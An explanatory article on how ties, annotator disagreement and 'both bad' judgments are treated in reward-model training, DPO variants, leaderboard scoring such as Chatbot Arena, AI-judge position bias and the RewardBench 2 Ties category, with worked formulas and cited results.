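The judge also favoured certain kinds of response on divided pairs. When one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When the prompt was unclear, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user what they meant. A chatbot trained to ask for clarification would therefore score lower, even though asking is a reasonable policy.

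### Rewards that include disagreement

Zhang and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean, which estimates how good people think the response is on average, and a variance, which estimates how much they disagree.

To train it, the researchers divide the possible differences between two rewards into ranges, one for each label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The same limits apply in the other direction. The model then learns to predict what share of annotators will give each label.

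Suppose the average difference between two responses is 0. If annotators vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.3, this scheme predicts that 90% of them will declare a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will, while 23% will significantly prefer the first response and another 23% will significantly prefer the second. An ordinary reward model would predict a difference of 0 in both cases.

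The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each model could identify strongly divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen strongly divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agree. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

Treating a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement worked no better than guessing for ordinary reward models, which had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49. On MultiPref, the reward model with a mean and variance scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on combined labels. The two models were about equally accurate at predicting annotators' preferences (66.4% and 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 did best, with an AUROC of 0.648.

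Even so, a model with an AUROC of 0.615 puts the two pairs in the wrong order nearly four times in ten. It is too unreliable to replace a group of annotators, but it could help a developer decide which pairs to show to more people. The researchers used a distributional model in roughly this way on WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge. They read the 50 prompts the model rated most divisive and found that 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear.

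### Letting annotators mark every defensible answer

Another approach is to let annotators mark every rating they consider reasonable instead of picking one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* for tasks in which more than one rating is reasonable, a condition they call rating indeterminacy.

Suppose ten annotators must choose between the garden poems and split five to five. All ten may have thought either choice was defensible and picked one arbitrarily, or five may have firmly preferred the funny poem and five the sad one. The votes are the same either way, but if annotators could mark both choices as reasonable, all ten would do so in the first case and none in the second.

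Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the instructions specify what to do when several ratings are reasonable, infinitely many patterns of opinion could produce the same forced-choice results. Collecting more forced choices can't show which pattern is correct. The simplest fix they suggest for comparisons is a clearly defined tie option. But if a tie means that either choice is defensible, ties will still include both equal responses and matters of taste.

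The researchers also tested how forced choices affect the selection of an AI judge. The experiment covered 11 rating tasks, on properties such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, and eight commercial language models (nine according to the abstract). The models rated each item repeatedly, both by picking one answer and by marking every reasonable one. The human ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers simulated which other answers people would have accepted. For each measure of agreement, they selected the model that agreed best with people, then checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was.

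Judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with ratings that listed every reasonable answer. In one fluency task, using forced-choice ratings led to the selection of GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. The problem arose because models, and presumably people, can consider the same answers reasonable and still pick different ones when they have to choose.

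The size of this benefit for real annotators is uncertain. When the simulated people rarely accepted a second answer, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as the new method. The experiment didn't measure how often real people would accept one, and its tasks involved rating individual outputs rather than comparing pairs. Marking several answers may also take annotators more effort, but a project may not need it for every item. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to recover most of the benefit.

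### What to do in each case

If the responses are equal, the right label is a tie. Training can then use the pair as evidence that the gap between their rewards should be small.

If the annotator can't tell which response is better, the right label is a skip. For the lease question, the developer could then send the pair to a lawyer, since asking ten more people without legal training would only add ten guesses. Skipped pairs need this kind of follow-up, or the hardest subjects will gradually disappear from the training data.

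If the responses are good in ways that can't be compared, a clearer prompt may help. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two problems that can leave a task without a single correct answer. An ambiguous instruction lacks the context needed to tell what the speaker wants, while a vague one depends on a poorly defined concept. The request for a garden poem is ambiguous, and adding "for her birthday card" would probably favour the funny poem. If annotators don't know what "better" means, the developer should clarify the labelling guidelines instead.

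Developers often can't ask the original user for more context, and inventing it would change the task. A separate "matter of taste" label would at least distinguish the poems from responses that really are equal. Developers can use the small-improvement test to check how annotators apply the two labels. After a small but noticeable improvement to one response, most equal pairs should get a clear winner, while many matters of taste should not.

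If annotators hold firm and opposite preferences, the developer needs more annotators to measure the split. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. Four annotators will all agree 41% of the time, and the developer will then see no sign of the disagreement. With ten annotators, this happens only 11% of the time. The developer should also keep the individual labels, because an average of 0 can mean either that everyone was indifferent or that half the group strongly disagreed with the other half.

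Ten annotators per pair would be expensive for a whole dataset. It is cheaper to start by asking annotators to explain each tie in a sample. If nearly all of those ties mean "equal", a single tie button is probably enough for that project.

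## What happens to ties in training?

Suppose an annotator compares the two egg answers and marks a tie. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a tie no probability, so a developer training a reward model has to decide what to do with the label. The easiest choice is to drop the pair. The developer could also record either answer as better at random, train the model to predict that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, or switch to a formula that includes a tie as a third outcome. These treatments produce different reward gaps, even between responses that annotators can easily tell apart.

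### Dropping, coin flips and the half target

Many developers drop ties, as Anthropic did in 2022. But then nothing keeps the rewards of the two egg answers close together. If other pairs have taught the model to prefer detail, it may score the long answer far above the short one, even though the annotator marked them as a tie.

To make use of the tie, a developer can set a target of one half. The loss for the pair is:

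loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

Here d is the reward gap and σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is 0. Its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the gap grows, is:

gradient = σ(d) − ½

A tie can be given a target of 0.5, halfway between the targets for a win by the first response (1) and a win by the second (0). If d is the first response's score minus the second's, the gradient of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.5. This is the average of the gradients for the two possible winners, which are σ(d) − 1 if the first response wins and σ(d) if the second does. When the gap is 0, the gradient is 0, so the tie changes nothing. When the gap is 2, the gradient is 0.38, and training narrows the gap. If the first response is labelled better instead, training pushes the gap further in its favour, however wide it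 already is. Christiano and colleagues used the 0.5 target for tied video clips.

Coin flips have the same effect on average as the half target, because each response wins half the time. But a single toss on the egg pair pushes the gap in a random direction, whereas the half target leaves a gap of 0 unchanged. A large network can also memorise individual labels, and then the random pushes don't cancel out. A developer who already has a tie label has little reason to toss a coin. Coin flips are more useful as a model of annotators who have no tie button and pick at random.

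### Ties as a third outcome

Statisticians worked out formulas for ties long before chatbots existed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapted two of them to language models. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one in 1967:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(−d))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) / ((1 + ν exp(−d)) (1 + ν exp(d)))

Here d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Reversing the sign of d in the first line gives the probability that B wins.

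Rao and Kupper reasoned that people can't sense very small differences. In their model, an annotator perceives the reward gap with random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold. The threshold is log ν, where ν is the tie parameter. If ν is 1, the threshold is 0, ties never happen, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. If ν is 3, the threshold is 1.10 and responses with equal rewards tie half the time.

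Roger Davidson published the other formula in 1970. With τ as its tie parameter, it is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2τ exp(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2τ exp(−d/2) / (1 + exp(−d) + 2τ exp(−d/2))

The parameter τ is the ratio of ties to wins when two responses are equal. A value of 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model, and a value of 1 means that equal responses tie half the time. Davidson wanted to preserve a rule from choice theory that Rao and Kupper's formula breaks. Under this rule, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is exp(d), where d is the reward gap, however many ties there are.

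In both formulas, ties become rarer as the gap grows, so training on a tie pulls the gap towards 0. That suits the two egg answers but not the lease question, so a developer should remove "can't tell" labels before using either formula.

### How far the gap shifts

The example below shows the size of the effect, using numbers calculated from the two formulas rather than taken from a dataset or published result.

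Suppose annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, and the true reward gap between two responses is 2. The stronger response then wins 71.1% of comparisons, ties 24.6% and loses 4.3%.

If the developer drops the ties, the stronger response wins 94.3% of the remaining comparisons. Fitting Bradley-Terry to that win rate gives a gap of about 2.8, which is too wide. If the developer splits the ties evenly, by flipping coins or using a target of one half, the stronger response wins 83.4% of the comparisons. The fitted gap is about 1.6, which is too narrow.

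The error depends on the true gap and on which formula describes the annotators. In this table, equal responses tie half the time under both formulas:

| True gap | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, ties split | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 3.51 | 4 | 2 |

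If annotators follow Davidson's formula, dropping ties is harmless, because the ratio of wins to losses already gives the right gap in reward between two responses. Splitting ties halves every gap. Reinforcement learning weighs rewards against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so a developer can easily compensate by halving the penalty too, which leads to the same trained model.

The errors under Rao and Kupper's formula are harder to correct because they vary with the size of the gap. Dropping ties widens a true gap of 0.5 by 49% but a gap of 4 by only 26%. Small improvements therefore look too important compared with large ones, and no single adjustment to the penalty corrects both.

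None of these treatments changes which response scores higher. A developer who only checks how often a reward model picks the response people prefer won't notice the error.

### What forced choices do to the gap

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* proves that Bradley-Terry always underestimates a true difference when annotators follow Rao and Kupper's formula but have no tie button and choose at random when they would have declared a tie. The error is at most log((1 + ν²) / 2ν), or 0.51 when ν is 3. The proof does not cover ties that a developer drops, which make Bradley-Terry overestimate the difference.

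The paper also tests the idea with simulated labels, generated from an invented reward function using the Rao-Kupper formula. It trains one reward model with ties and another with forced choices. The model with ties recovered the true gaps more accurately, by an average of 0.021 when ν was 2 and 0.035 when ν was 10. Since the labels came from the same formula that the better model used, the result mainly confirms the mathematics.

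The harder test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 preference pairs, which contains no ties. The researchers assumed that some labels were forced ties and corrected the gaps during DPO training. For a very small model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on new pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters the same way and had two AI judges compare its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. Excluding comparisons the judges declared ties, the model trained with the correction won 55.8% according to Llama 3 70B and 53.7% according to Qwen2 72B.

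To get explicit ties, the researchers prompted the same two language models to judge whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5% of the dataset) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). Because so few ties would have had little effect on training, the researchers built smaller datasets with a larger share of them. As that share grew, a version of DPO with the Rao-Kupper formula increasingly outperformed ordinary DPO, most clearly when every pair was a tie.

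That last result is weaker evidence about learning from ties than it seems. DPO normally starts with every reward gap at 0, where a tie has no gradient under the Rao-Kupper formula, so a model trained only on ties should never change. Ordinary DPO, meanwhile, trained the model to prefer one of two responses that an AI judge considered equal. The experiment suggests that leaving a model alone is better than training it on arbitrary winners.

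### DPO with ties

In DPO, a reward gap of 0 means that the ratio between the two responses' probabilities is the same as in the reference copy, not that the model is equally likely to write either one. If the reference copy is ten times as likely to write the long egg answer as the short one, a tie label preserves that ratio. Chen and colleagues point out that ties therefore keep the trained model close to the reference.

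The formulas differ in how strongly they do this. The next table shows how strongly one label changes the gap when the gap is currently 2, calculated from the gradients in Chen and colleagues. Positive numbers mean the gap widens, and a "win" label means that the response that already scores higher was preferred.

| Treatment | Push from a win | Push from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 0.12 | None |
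| Coin flip | 0.12 | 0.12 or −0.88 |
| Half target | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.29 | −0.67 |
| Davidson, τ = 1 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

Chen and colleagues tried both formulas on translation and summarisation. For translation, a language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tie. The researchers still recorded which of the tied versions had scored higher so that ordinary DPO could use the pair.

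The summarisation dataset had no such scores. The researchers trained a DPO model on all of it, then, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15.3% of the pairs.

When ordinary DPO was trained on the tied pairs as if each had a winner, its translations and summaries got worse in nearly every comparison. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions used the same ties without this loss. Their output was only about as good as that of ordinary DPO trained on the clear pairs alone, but they had the advantage of staying closer to the reference model.

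The treatments differed much more in the reward gaps they produced. Chen and colleagues measured the gaps on new Chinese-to-English translations:

| Training method | Average gap, clear pairs | Average gap, tied pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties dropped | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO, each tie given a winner | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Davidson | 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

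With ties dropped, the average gap on tied pairs was close to 0 only because large positive and negative gaps cancelled out. For individual pairs, the model often predicted with near certainty that one of two equally good translations was better. The arithmetic in the worked example doesn't show this problem because it applies only to pairs with enough decisive labels to determine their gap. In practice, a dropped pair may have no other labels, so the model's estimate of its gap is a guess.

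Training with ties also made the model better at recognising them, but made it mistake more real differences for ties. When ties were dropped from training, the researchers' Rao-Kupper classifier identified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of tied ones. After training with ties using the Rao-Kupper formula, it identified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of tied ones.

Guo and colleagues tested a similar method, TODO, on chatbot responses. It uses the Rao-Kupper formula with a threshold of 0.5, at which equal responses tie 24% of the time. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which 0% to 30% were ties with equal GPT-4 scores. They also trained on votes by people on Chatbot Arena. These are the accuracies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on new pairs:

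| Training data | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.40% | 77.20% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.00% | 76.40% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.47% | 76.80% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.33% | 78.47% |

On the Chatbot Arena data, ties raised TODO's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and lowered DPO's by 1.1. This is the most relevant result in the three papers because people supplied the labels. But the differences are small. One percentage point is 15 pairs in a test set of 1,500, the size used for UltraFeedback.

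Other results from Guo and colleagues suggest that learning from ties doesn't explain all of TODO's advantage. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral 7B averaged 71.0% with TODO and 66.2% with DPO when the training data contained no ties. With 20% ties, the averages were 71.2% and 70.8%. Without ties, TODO differs from DPO only in requiring a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so either that requirement or chance must account for the 4.8-point difference.

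All three papers date from 2024, and their models are small and old by current standards. Apart from the Chatbot Arena votes, the ties came from close automatic scores or AI judges' opinions. A metric can give two translations nearly identical scores even when a person would clearly prefer one. At the time, Chen and colleagues knew of no substantial preference dataset in which annotators had marked ties.

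### Dropping ties against the half target

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared two of the treatments directly. It used preference labels to train world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. The tasks included a maze, a sliding-tile puzzle and Sokoban, a box-pushing game. A program with access to the correct outcome compared two predictions and labelled them a tie if they were equally wrong.

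The researchers either excluded these ties or gave them a target of one half. They repeated each comparison five times, with 10,000 labels per run, for a basic training method and for RENEW, which collects more labels where the model is uncertain. Lower numbers mean smaller prediction errors:

| Task | Method | Ties excluded | Half target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Basic | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze | RENEW | 0.022 | 0.022 |
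| Sliding tiles | Basic | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding tiles | RENEW | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | Basic | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban | RENEW | 0.078 | 0.085 |

The effects were small and inconsistent, and most fell within the margin of error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues kept excluding ties by default because they considered them uninformative.

The result may not carry over to chatbots. A program with access to the right answer records a tie only when two predictions are exactly equally wrong, but a person may call a tie for any of the reasons in the previous section. The experiment also measured prediction errors rather than reward gaps, and Chen and colleagues found the largest differences in reward gaps.

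The clearest lesson for developers is to avoid giving ties an arbitrary winner. Dropping ties is a reasonable default if only the order of responses matters. If the size of the reward gap also matters, as in reinforcement learning, the half target or a formula that accounts for ties is safer, provided that the tie label really means "equal". The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO produced output of similar quality, so the evidence doesn't favour either formula.

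### Weak preferences and the margin loss

A weak preference such as "slightly better" falls between a tie and a clear win. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training ignores the difference and treats every win alike. In the *Llama 2* report, Meta describes a loss that takes preference strength into account by subtracting a margin, m, from the reward gap:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

The margin is large for "significantly better" and small for "negligibly better / unsure". If it is 1 for the strongest grade and 0 for the weakest, the loss falls to 0.31 at a gap of 2 for a pair with the strongest grade and at a gap of 1 for a pair with the weakest.

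Meta trained reward models with and without the margin to isolate its effect. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs that were already easy because their responses differed clearly, and did little for close pairs. A larger margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes.

One reason may be that a margin of 0 is very different from a tie. If an annotator marks the long egg answer as "negligibly better / unsure", the loss is ordinary Bradley-Terry, and training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores. A target of 0.5 would hold that gap near 0.

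For a pair with a winner, the Rao-Kupper formula gives the margin loss with a fixed margin of log ν, so TODO without ties amounts to DPO with a margin of 0.5.

Wide margins on easy pairs can lead a reward model to rely on superficial cues. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, trained a reward model for generated videos with a version of Bradley-Terry that includes ties. Some of their pairs set a real video against a generated one. The model could use superficial cues to widen the gap on these easy pairs, which made it less sensitive to the fine differences in close pairs. Cheng and colleagues therefore capped the gap that counts on an easy pair at the recent average for close pairs. Beyond that cap, an easy pair has no further effect on training, whereas Meta's margin increases its effect.

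*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the reward model's single reward with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The model can then represent a tie as the chance that two answers get the same rating. Suppose it gives each egg answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. If the two ratings are independent, the answers have a 52% chance of being rated equally, and each has a 24% chance of being rated higher.

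But its training doesn't use that ability. The loss rewards only the probability that the chosen response gets a strictly higher rating than the rejected one, so equal ratings count against the model. If the dataset lists the long egg answer as chosen, training will still push its rating above the other answer's.

The method can also learn from labels that rate each response as good, normal or bad. Adding these labels raised the average score on three reward-model benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. When the average included a fourth benchmark, which the paper describes as contaminated, three of the four models did slightly worse with the extra labels. Unlike a preference strength, these labels can record that both egg answers are good. But the training method still favours the chosen answer within the "good" range, so two answers with the same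 label are not treated as equal.

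## How should ties count when models are compared?

Leaderboards use pairwise comparisons to rank finished models. They usually apply the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models instead of single responses, so each model gets one score. How ties are counted affects these scores, just as it affects reward gaps in training.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 60% of its comparisons with C. The score gap in each pair is 0.41, so A scores 0.81 above C. The formula then predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

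### How Chatbot Arena counts votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors type any prompt and vote on the answers of two unnamed models. They learn the models' names only after voting. Visitors who can't choose may continue the conversation or press "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

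The site originally used Elo, the rating system from chess. After each vote, Elo changes a model's rating by K × (result − expected result), where K sets the size of the step. The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. Suppose K is 10 and the ratings give A a 64% chance of beating B. A win raises A's rating by 3.6 points, a loss lowers it by 6.4 and a draw lowers it by 1.4. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so a draw brings the two ratings closer together.

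Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with Bradley-Terry scores because these have better statistical properties. Their method accepts any vote between 0 and 1, so it can represent a tie. According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the site processed a draw as a win and a loss at the same time. With the numbers above, A would then lose 2.8 points, twice as many as if the draw counted as half a win, unless the site gave each of the two updates half the usual weight.

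Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, so a "both are bad" vote can't record that both models failed. If a leaderboard counts that vote as a draw, the lower-rated model's score rises even though the visitor rejected its answer.

The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Arena has published the code behind all its current leaderboards, with an example that fits a Bradley-Terry model. In a policy updated in April 2026, Arena says it has logged every change to its method since July 2025, so outsiders can check how it treats ties.

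Ties between models on the leaderboard are separate from tied votes. Arena now gives every model its own rank and a "rank spread", which is the best and worst rank consistent with the models' confidence intervals. Two models' spreads can overlap even if no visitor ever pressed "tie".

### Do draws show that two models are equal?

Tang and colleagues doubted that a draw between two chatbots suggests they are about equally strong, as it does for chess players. If a user asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will both answer Paris, and the user will probably declare a draw because the question was easy.

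The researchers tested this idea on three public sets of votes from the site. One had 106,000 votes on 55 text models, another had 24,000 on 13 search systems, and the third had 30,000 on 17 models that can interpret images. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of each set.

They replayed the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws. Both versions still had to predict draws, and predicted one when the two models' expected chances of winning were close enough.

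Ignoring draws made the predictions slightly more accurate under all four rating systems. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (another chess system) and 0.5% for TrueSkill (Microsoft's system for matching players on Xbox Live). On the search data, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come simply from making fewer updates. Ignoring draws also improved predictions of draws.

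These gains may not carry over fully to the leaderboard. Tang and colleagues updated the ratings after every vote, whereas Chiang and colleagues describe fitting the scores to all the votes at once.

To find out when draws happen, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 text votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of votes are normally draws, these ratios correspond to draw rates of about 48% and 47%.

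Draws were less common on the most subjective prompts. Visitors who ask for a poem, for example, may well know which kind they like.

Across all 106,000 text votes, draws were barely more likely when the two models had similar ratings. The draw rate was about the same at most rating differences, and was slightly lower only in the 10% of votes with the widest differences, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

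The evidence about prompts is limited, partly because an AI model supplied the ratings. Many easy prompts are also objective, so the two ratios may largely describe the same prompts. Easy prompts can't explain most draws, because draws were about as common as usual at every other difficulty level.

The finding about closeness seems to conflict with *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which found more ties between closely matched models. A pair's tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with its margin, which is how far the stronger model's share of the decisive votes exceeds 50%.

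*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared tie rates across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, while Tang and colleagues examined individual votes, where differences between prompts add much more noise. The first paper measured how close two models were by their results against each other, and Tang and colleagues used the models' overall ratings.

The two studies may also have counted different votes as ties. The median tie rate in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* was 11.4%, far below the 30–40% in Tang and colleagues' data. Tang and colleagues' figure may include "both are bad" votes, which two models of very different ability can receive on a hard question.

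The two results are compatible if a single draw is weak evidence that two models are equal but an unusually high rate of draws over hundreds of votes suggests that they are close.

### Three ways to count the same votes

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also compares three ways to encode ties. A developer can drop them, give each model half a vote, or count every tie against the model that comes first in the pair, an option the paper calls pessimistic.

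The way ties are counted changes how many votes a comparison seems to need. For a pair with a smaller margin than 90% of pairs, the margin was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with half votes and 0.093 with the pessimistic encoding. The paper estimates that a developer would need 186, 300 and 385 votes, respectively, for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Its approximation, 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, gives lower numbers (149, 239 and 304). By either method, the pessimistic encoding requires roughly twice as many votes as dropping ties.

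Suppose 100 people compare models A and B. A gets 42 votes, B gets 28, and 30 people declare a tie. The last column uses the paper's approximation:

| Treatment of ties | A's share of the vote | Margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 42 of 70 (60%) | 0.10 for A | 263 decisive votes |
| Half a vote each | 57 of 100 (57%) | 0.07 for A | 537 |
| Count against A | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.08 for B | 411 |
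| Count against B | 72 of 100 (72%) | 0.22 for A | 54 |

Dropping ties makes the comparison look easier to settle in two ways. A's lead of 14 votes becomes a larger share of the votes counted, and the required number of votes excludes ties. If 30% of voters declare a tie, the developer needs about 375 votes to get 263 decisive ones.

Counting ties as half votes actually requires about 375, the same as dropping ties. The figure of 537 is too high because the approximation assumes that every vote goes entirely to one model, and half votes vary less. The two treatments therefore provide equally strong evidence about which model is better, but dropping ties makes the difference look larger.

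Counting ties against A reverses the result, even though more people preferred A. This could still be right if A costs more and the developer will switch only if most people notice an improvement. In this example, only 42% noticed one.

Tang and colleagues' results favour ignoring draws when ranking models by ability. But someone choosing a chatbot may also want to know that 30 out of 100 people saw no difference, which a win rate of 60% does not show. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

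### When an AI judge contradicts itself

AI judges can produce ties without finding two responses equal. They may favour a response because of where it appears, a problem known as position bias. A common precaution is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and count a win only if it picks the same response both times. Otherwise, the pair counts as a tie.

Suppose a judge can't tell which of the two egg answers is better and picks whichever comes first 80% of the time. If it sees each such pair in both orders and its two verdicts are independent, it contradicts itself on 68% of pairs and picks the same answer twice on the other 32%. A judge that guesses without position bias contradicts itself on only 50%. If contradictions count as ties, the more biased judge produces more ties, and both judges often name a winner when they see no difference.

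Swapping the order stops position from helping either model, since each answer wins equally often when position decides the verdict. But the resulting tie rate is a poor estimate of how often two answers are equally good. It helps to give the judge an explicit tie option and count the ties it declares separately from its inconsistent verdicts.

Scoring each response on its own avoids the problem of order, but it can produce ties because the scale is coarse. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to critique one response at a time and then score it from 0 to 10. They counted two responses with the same score as a tie and gave each tie half credit for accuracy, which matches the average result of random guessing.

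The largest version of the model tied on 8.2% of pairs on average across several benchmarks. The rate ranged from 5.0% on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, to 11.3% on a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Averaging two scores per response reduced the tie rate to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%.

Average accuracy rose from 77.2% with one score to 81.4% with eight. Breaking all the resolved ties correctly would have added less than four percentage points, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong choices.

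Song and colleagues suggest the remaining ties are probably genuinely ambiguous. But averages of eight scores rarely match exactly, even for equally good responses. A pair scored 7.50 and 7.51 no longer counts as a tie, although the difference may be noise. The benchmarks list a better response for every pair, so they reward a model for breaking ties and can't test whether it recognises equally good answers.

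### Testing reward models on several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for ties. The benchmark contains 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones. The sixth, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

The Ties score combines two requirements. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct answers.

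Suppose a reward model scores "red" 5, "green" 4.6, "violet" 4.2 and the incorrect answer "brown" 2. It meets both requirements because violet is 2.2 above brown, while the correct answers differ by at most 0.8. Another model scores the same answers 7, 5, 3 and 2. All its correct answers beat brown, but it fails the second requirement because red is 4 above violet and violet is only 1 above brown. Reinforcement learning with those rewards would push a chatbot harder to choose "red" over "violet" than to choose "violet" over "brown".

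However, a reward model can meet the requirements without treating correct answers as equal. A model that scores red 10, violet 5 and brown −1 passes, even though the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer red to violet 99% of the time.

These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues report for leading models of 2025:

| Model | Average over six categories | Ties |
|---|---|---|
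| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

Among the 21 top models listed in the paper, LMUnit had the highest Ties score but not the highest average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest Ties score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average was less than nine points below Skywork's, but its Ties score was 14 points lower.

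Some later work leaves the category out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation method, which leaves 1,763 prompts. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) also excludes it, because its test requires a single best response. That paper examines how well the probabilities implied by a reward model's scores match how often its choices are correct. Prompts with several correct answers would have been useful here, because the right prediction for them is that no single answer is best.

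## What should an annotator do when both responses are bad?

Both responses in the Moon pair are wrong: they answer 1968 and 1959, and the correct answer is 1969. The annotator could pick the less bad answer, reject both, skip the item or write a correct answer. Few projects offer all four options, and each option gives the developer different information.

### Picking the less bad response

A label that favours 1968 trains the reward model to assign it a higher reward than 1959. To give such a label, the annotator needs to know what makes one bad response worse than another.

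When two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, OpenAI instructed annotators in the final evaluation of InstructGPT to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an end user. If the task didn't make clear which one that was, they were to mark a tie.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain. One response recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas, and the other recommends ironing the stain, which sets it in the cloth. Neither helps, but the first could injure someone, so it ranks lower. In the Moon pair, neither year is obviously more harmful, so the responses tie under this rule.

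NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference focus on how much errors matter, not how many there are. In their example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 answers that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and Response 2 that England won on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won on 14 July in Berlin, so Response 1 contains two errors and Response 2 only one. But the user asked who won, and only Response 1 names the right team, so it ranks higher.

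Under the guidelines, a misleading response is preferred to a completely wrong one with the grade "better", the middle of three grades of preference strength. An annotator could reasonably give the Euro 2024 pair that grade, even though neither response is fully correct.

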